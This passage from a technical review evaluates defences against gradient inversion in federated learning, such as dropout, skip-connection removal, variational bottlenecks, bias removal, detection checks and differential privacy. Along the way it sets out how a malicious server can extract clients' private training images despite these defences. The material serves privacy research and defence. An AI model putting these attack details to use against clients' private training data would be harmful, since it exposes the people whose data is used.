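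Raising the dropout rate did not give the client a useful defence on BERT. When Feng and colleagues increased the rate from 0.1 to 0.4, GRAB recovered less of the text, but still a large part of it. The model's Matthews correlation coefficient on its classification task fell from 0.77 to 0, which is no better than guessing. They trained for only two epochs, and a model with more dropout may need longer to learn, so the test doesn't establish that every model would become useless at p = 0.4.

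## Whether the architecture can serve as a defence

Designers usually add pooling and dropout to make a network train better, and any privacy is a by-product. Some researchers instead choose layers for the privacy they offer. A client that adds noise to its updates or encrypts them loses accuracy or uses more computing time in every round, while a well-chosen layer might protect its data without either drawback.

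Boenisch and colleagues recommend aggressive compression and dropout, although many images stayed recognisable when they tested such layers. Other proposals are meant to remove something the attacks need, such as enough equations to solve for the input or a bias gradient to divide by.

### Leaving the server short of equations

Zhu and Blaschko treat rank deficiency as a design goal. They used their rank analysis index to find the layer in a ResNet-18 on which recovery depends most, which is in the third of the network's eight blocks. Removing that block's skip connection raises the index substantially. In a standard ResNet-18, this is the first block to halve the height and width of the feature maps. Its output has half as many values as its input, which probably explains why the skip connection matters so much there.

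The original network and two variants, each missing one skip connection, were trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and then attacked with Geiping and colleagues' gradient matching. Removing the third block's skip connection nearly tripled the mean squared error of the reconstructions. Removing the eighth block's, which isn't critical according to the index, made little difference. Both variants classified images as well as the original or slightly better.

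This is good evidence that a designer can make a passive attack harder without losing accuracy. But a reconstructed image may still be recognisable when its error is three times as large, and the index counts the equations from only one gradient. If a client trains on the same image again in a later round, the weights will have changed, so the gradient will provide new equations.

A second gradient on the same input can supply missing equations, as the small convolution from the start shows. With δ = (−0.4, −0.1, −0.3), its two weight gradients gave two equations for four unknown inputs. If the client computes another gradient on the same input with δ = (−0.2, −0.3, 0.1), both new weight gradients are −0.20. This gives two more equations, and the four together have only one solution. The server still has to know δ both times, and the client has to send gradients for that one image alone.

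### Activations that let every image through

Trap weights separate the images in a batch because ReLU gives an inactive neuron a gradient of zero. With Leaky ReLU, every image contributes to every neuron's gradient. Boenisch and colleagues point out that this can prevent the extraction of individual images.

How well a leaky ReLU hides the images depends on its slope for negative values and the batch size. Suppose the slope is 0.01, only one image activates a neuron, and the loss is equally sensitive to the neuron's output for every image. In a batch of 20, the other 19 images together have 0.19 times the weight of the active one, so the ratio formula returns a picture that is 84% the active image and 16% an average of the rest. Extraction-recall would be zero, but the image would be easy to recognise. In a batch of 100, the active image's share falls to about half.

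Leaky ReLU does not stop Fowl and colleagues' imprint module, in which the loss is equally sensitive to every neuron's output for a given image. An image below both of two neighbouring thresholds makes the same small contribution to both neurons' gradients, so subtracting one neuron's gradients from the other's removes it. An image between the thresholds leaves 0.99 times its usual contribution in both the weight and bias gradients after subtraction, and dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient recovers the image exactly.

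The change also helps a server that solves the convolutional equations, because the server can undo Leaky ReLU but not ReLU. A client that trains on single images could therefore be worse off.

### Random bottlenecks

A variational bottleneck inserts random numbers into the network. An encoder turns the features into means μ and standard deviations σ. The client draws random numbers ε from a standard normal distribution and computes b = μ + σε. A decoder then turns b back into features for the next layer. An extra term in the loss keeps the distribution of b close to standard normal.

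This disrupts gradient matching for the same reason as an unknown dropout mask, since the server doesn't know which random numbers the client drew.

PRECODE, an early defence of this kind, places the bottleneck just before the output layer. Scheliga, Mäder and Seeland (2023), in *Privacy Preserving Federated Learning with Convolutional Variational Bottlenecks*, found that the random numbers mainly disturb the gradients of the decoder and the layers after it, so the server can get around the defence by leaving those gradients out and matching the rest. On 128 CIFAR-10 images and a small convolutional network, ordinary gradient matching recovered no images with PRECODE in place, while the modified attack recovered 85.94%. They counted an image as recovered if its SSIM was at least 0.5.

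Placing the bottleneck earlier in the network leaves the server fewer usable gradients. But PRECODE uses dense layers, which need many weights where the feature maps are large, so Scheliga and colleagues built a bottleneck from convolutions instead. The table gives their results for the same network.

| Bottleneck | SSIM | Images recovered | Accuracy | Added parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 96.88% | 62.53% | – |
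| PRECODE before the output layer | 0.63 | 85.94% | 62.74% | 9.3% |
| PRECODE after the first convolution | 0.30 | 0.78% | 60.24% | 114.1% |
| Convolutional, after the first convolution | 0.21 | 0% | 67.17% | 9.9% |

The gain in accuracy depended on the settings. With 1 × 1 kernels in the encoder instead of 5 × 5, accuracy was 62.01%, slightly below the unprotected network's. With 5 × 5 kernels but a much smaller weight on the extra loss term, it was about 63%. The gain was also smaller for bigger models, at one percentage point for a ResNet-18 and 0.1 for a vision transformer. The defence lowered accuracy only slightly or not at all in these networks, but the attack still succeeded on 7.81% of a set of chest X-rays.

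The low scores don't prove that the image is missing from the gradient. The attack could still use the gradients of the first convolution and the encoder, which hold about 7,600 numbers for an image of 3,072 values. A server might also search for the random numbers along with the image, as the Dropout Inversion Attack does with dropout masks. In this network, that would add 8 × 14 × 14 = 1,568 unknowns per image. Scheliga and colleagues' attack discards the disturbed gradients instead, so their results don't show how well such a search would work.

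### Removing the biases

Scheliga and colleagues also propose removing the bias from every dense layer to stop analytic recovery. In their test on a network of four dense layers, this barely changed accuracy, which was 59.91% with biases and 59.98% without. Accuracy does not show, however, whether removing the biases protects the data.

For a single example, the weight gradient is still δxᵀ. In the three-pixel example from the start, with x = (0.2, 0.7, 0.5), the first neuron's row is (−0.08, −0.28, −0.20). Without the bias gradient, the server can't read δ, but it can divide the row by the entry furthest from zero, which gives (0.29, 1, 0.71). This is the original image, about 1.4 times as bright.

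Removing the bias hides only the overall brightness. A face or handwriting stays as legible as before, as with the rescaled images in LOKI. If the brightest pixel is pure white, the recovered image is exact. If the client first subtracts the average pixel value, the sign of δ also becomes ambiguous, so the server recovers two candidates: an image with the wrong contrast and its photographic negative. A person looking at both can usually tell which is the negative.

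A passive server can often find the missing factor too, because the factor is a single number. It can run the picture through the network at different brightness levels and keep the level whose gradient matches the client's. In a network without biases, two levels may match, as with the twin data described earlier.

When a dense layer follows convolutional layers, the rows of its gradient give the feature map up to a scale factor. A search that compares features by cosine similarity is unaffected by this factor. If the server solves the convolutional gradients instead, an error in the factor only changes the brightness of the recovered image. For example, if the server takes the features to be twice their true size, it takes δ to be half its true size, and solving the gradient constraints with that δ gives the right image at twice its brightness.

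R-GAP works without biases, so Scheliga and colleagues are wrong to claim that analytic attacks, including R-GAP, require them. Trap weights don't need biases either. Removing biases does take away the thresholds that the imprint module relies on, and the bias gradients that Bouros and Liavas use to narrow the search for a batch.

### A server that changes the design

These measures protect a client only while the server leaves them in place, an objection Boenisch and colleagues raise to their own list of defences. In federated learning the server normally chooses the architecture, and an untrusted server has an incentive to choose one that leaks. It can restore the skip connection, replace Leaky ReLU with ReLU or leave out the pooling layers.

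The server often doesn't need to change the architecture. In a variational bottleneck, it can make the means a thousand times larger and the decoder's weights a thousand times smaller, so that the random noise hardly matters. If a dense layer has no bias but the convolutional layers do, the server can set one filter's weights to zero and its bias to 1, which makes the filter output 1 at every position. A dense weight attached to one of these outputs then acts as a bias, and its gradient is δ.

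Architecture can still protect clients from someone who reads the updates but can't alter the model, such as an intruder with access to the server's records. Boenisch and colleagues also mention that trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor, can prevent the server from manipulating the model. They caution that side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from effects such as timing, are still possible on this hardware.

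### What a client can check

Clients can also inspect the model before they train it. Wang and Li (2025) argue in *Hear No Evil* that attacks by malicious servers either leave visible traces or depend on conditions that are rare in practice.

Inserted layers are the easiest to defend against. If the client builds the network from its own definition and loads only the weights from the server, common software either reports an error or ignores the weights of any unknown layer. This doesn't help if the server also supplies the code that defines the network.

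Identity filters are also easy to spot. The client can divide the largest weight in each filter by the sum of the others, ignoring signs. The result is about 0.04 for a filter with 27 weights of similar size, while for an exact identity filter the client would be dividing by zero. An active server that needs identity filters to carry the image to the dense layer is therefore easier to catch in a convolutional network than in a dense one. But the check detects only one way of preserving an image. Even if all of a layer's weights look ordinary, its input can be recovered from its outputs when enough of them are independent and the activation function doesn't destroy the values.

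Another test compares the gradients of the examples in a batch. For each layer, the client divides the length of the largest gradient by the summed lengths of the others. A value above 1 suggests that the server has made one example dominate the layer's gradient. Wang and Li found that this test misses the imprint module. On a ResNet-18 with 128 bins, the values stayed close to 0, although the module's repeated weights were obvious on inspection. The module leaks many images through different neurons, so no single image dominates the layer's gradient.

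SEER, an attack from 2024, is much harder to notice because the server trains the network's weights together with a secret decoder, leaving no handmade pattern to find. It can extract one image from a batch of 512. Wang and Li attribute this success to batch normalisation, a layer that rescales each feature using its average and spread across the batch. This lets the server target a relative property, such as being the darkest image. Every batch has a darkest image, so the attack can succeed more than 90% of the time, compared with a limit of 37% for fixed thresholds.

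Wang and Li conclude that SEER is impractical because newer networks normalise each image separately and clients usually take several training steps. The argument is plausible for such systems, but many ResNets still use batch normalisation, including the ResNet-18 in their own experiments.

Their general detector takes five training steps on 128 local examples, tracks statistics of the layers that attacks usually alter, and flags unusually large changes. The check took less than a second on a computer with a high-end graphics card, so a phone would probably need longer. The highest score was below 4,000 in normal training and almost 100 billion under an attack that isolates one class. However, the simpler gradient comparison also catches that attack. The detailed figures don't cover trap weights or SEER, which are harder to detect.

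Boenisch and colleagues doubt that clients can detect trap weights with certainty. For complex images the best scaling factor is close to 1, so the weights look almost random. A client can't verify where the weights came from either, because it has no access to the other clients' data. An untampered model can also perform poorly on unusual data, so poor accuracy doesn't prove tampering. A passive server doesn't alter the model, so inspecting the model can't detect passive recovery, and clients need another defence against it.

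### Protection that does not depend on the architecture

#### Larger batches and averaging

Larger batches lower the chance that any one image leaks. With trap weights on 3,000 neurons, extraction-recall on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.5% for batches of 20 to 41.4% for batches of 200. The server would still recover about 83 images from the large batch, compared with about 189 if the client had sent gradients for the same 200 images in ten batches of 20. Averaging the gradients of several batches before sending them reduces the leak further.

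This defence works against both passive and active servers, but it does not guarantee that any particular image is protected. The client also has to control its own training program, because otherwise the server can request small batches or send a wider layer.

#### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation and homomorphic encryption are meant to stop a server from analysing each client's gradients separately. Both require extra computation, and the summed gradients can still leak information about the inputs.

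An active server can also get around the aggregation by sending different models to different clients. If everyone except the target receives weights that produce zero gradients, the sum is the target's update. Boenisch and colleagues tried this with random weights for the target and recovered about as many images as in their passive attack. LOKI also relies on sending each client a different model. Clients could detect both attacks by comparing their models, if they had a channel the server didn't control.

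#### Noise with a guarantee

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. With a privacy budget of ε = 4, adding or removing a record changes that probability by a factor of at most e⁴, or about 55, apart from a small chance of failure. Training methods usually achieve this by shortening any gradient that exceeds a set limit, then adding random noise in proportion to that limit. The guarantee holds against any attack the server uses and any weights it sends, provided someone the client trusts adds the noise.

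Boenisch and colleagues distinguish three ways of adding noise for differential privacy. In central differential privacy, the server adds the noise, so clients have no protection if the server is malicious. In local differential privacy, each client adds enough noise to protect itself, which greatly reduces accuracy. In distributed differential privacy, each client adds only a share of the noise and relies on secure aggregation to combine the shares. With 101 clients, each share has a tenth of the full standard deviation, so a server that isolates one update sees far less noise than the privacy guarantee requires.

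Stopping a known attack takes much less noise than providing a meaningful privacy guarantee. In CIFAR-10 tests by Scheliga and colleagues, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 times the maximum gradient length prevented every recovery and lowered accuracy from 62.53% to 60.77%, but it was far too little for such a guarantee. With a hundred times as much noise, accuracy fell to 49.87%.

*A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for ε = 4. The experiments used CIFAR-10 with 20 clients and measured how well gradient matching recovered single images. CENTAUR and PPSGD combine noise with parts of the model that each client does not share.

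| Method | SSIM of recovered images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 0.64 | 70.02% |
| Federated averaging with noise | 0.27 | 29.12% |
| CENTAUR | 0.27 | 50.85% |
| PPSGD | 0.28 | 52.17% |
| HyperFL | 0.27 | 71.98% |

*A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) mathematically analyses the trade-off between protecting the data and training well. For a simplified type of loss function, doubling the noise roughly doubles the guaranteed minimum distance between the original data and a reconstruction, but quadruples the upper bound on the loss that remains after training. Their method, NODE, adds noise only at right angles to the true gradient so that training keeps its direction. They report a better trade-off than existing defences on photographs and chest X-rays, but their safety result covers only inversion and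 does not guarantee differential privacy.

#### Changing what the client sends

HyperFL, the last row of the table, is an architectural defence that adds no noise. Each client keeps its classifier and a list of numbers private. A second network, the hypernetwork, turns this list into the weights of the convolutional layers, and the client shares only the hypernetwork. In these tests, HyperFL protected the images about as well as noise did, with slightly better accuracy than ordinary federated averaging. But each client had to send about 6.9 million parameters instead of 106,400. Guo and colleagues introduce a compressed version, HyperFL++, to reduce the amount sent.

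Guo and colleagues argue that inversion is infeasible because the server never sees the classifier. The test of bias removal is a reason for some caution. In the uncompressed version, the hypernetwork's last layer is a dense layer that outputs the convolutional weights. After a single training step, each nonzero row of that layer's gradient is therefore proportional to the gradient of the convolutional weights. The server still lacks the classifier, so it can't recover an image from this alone. But it can learn more from the hypernetwork than Guo and colleagues assume, and an attack designed for the hypernetwork could do better than the standard gradient matching they used.
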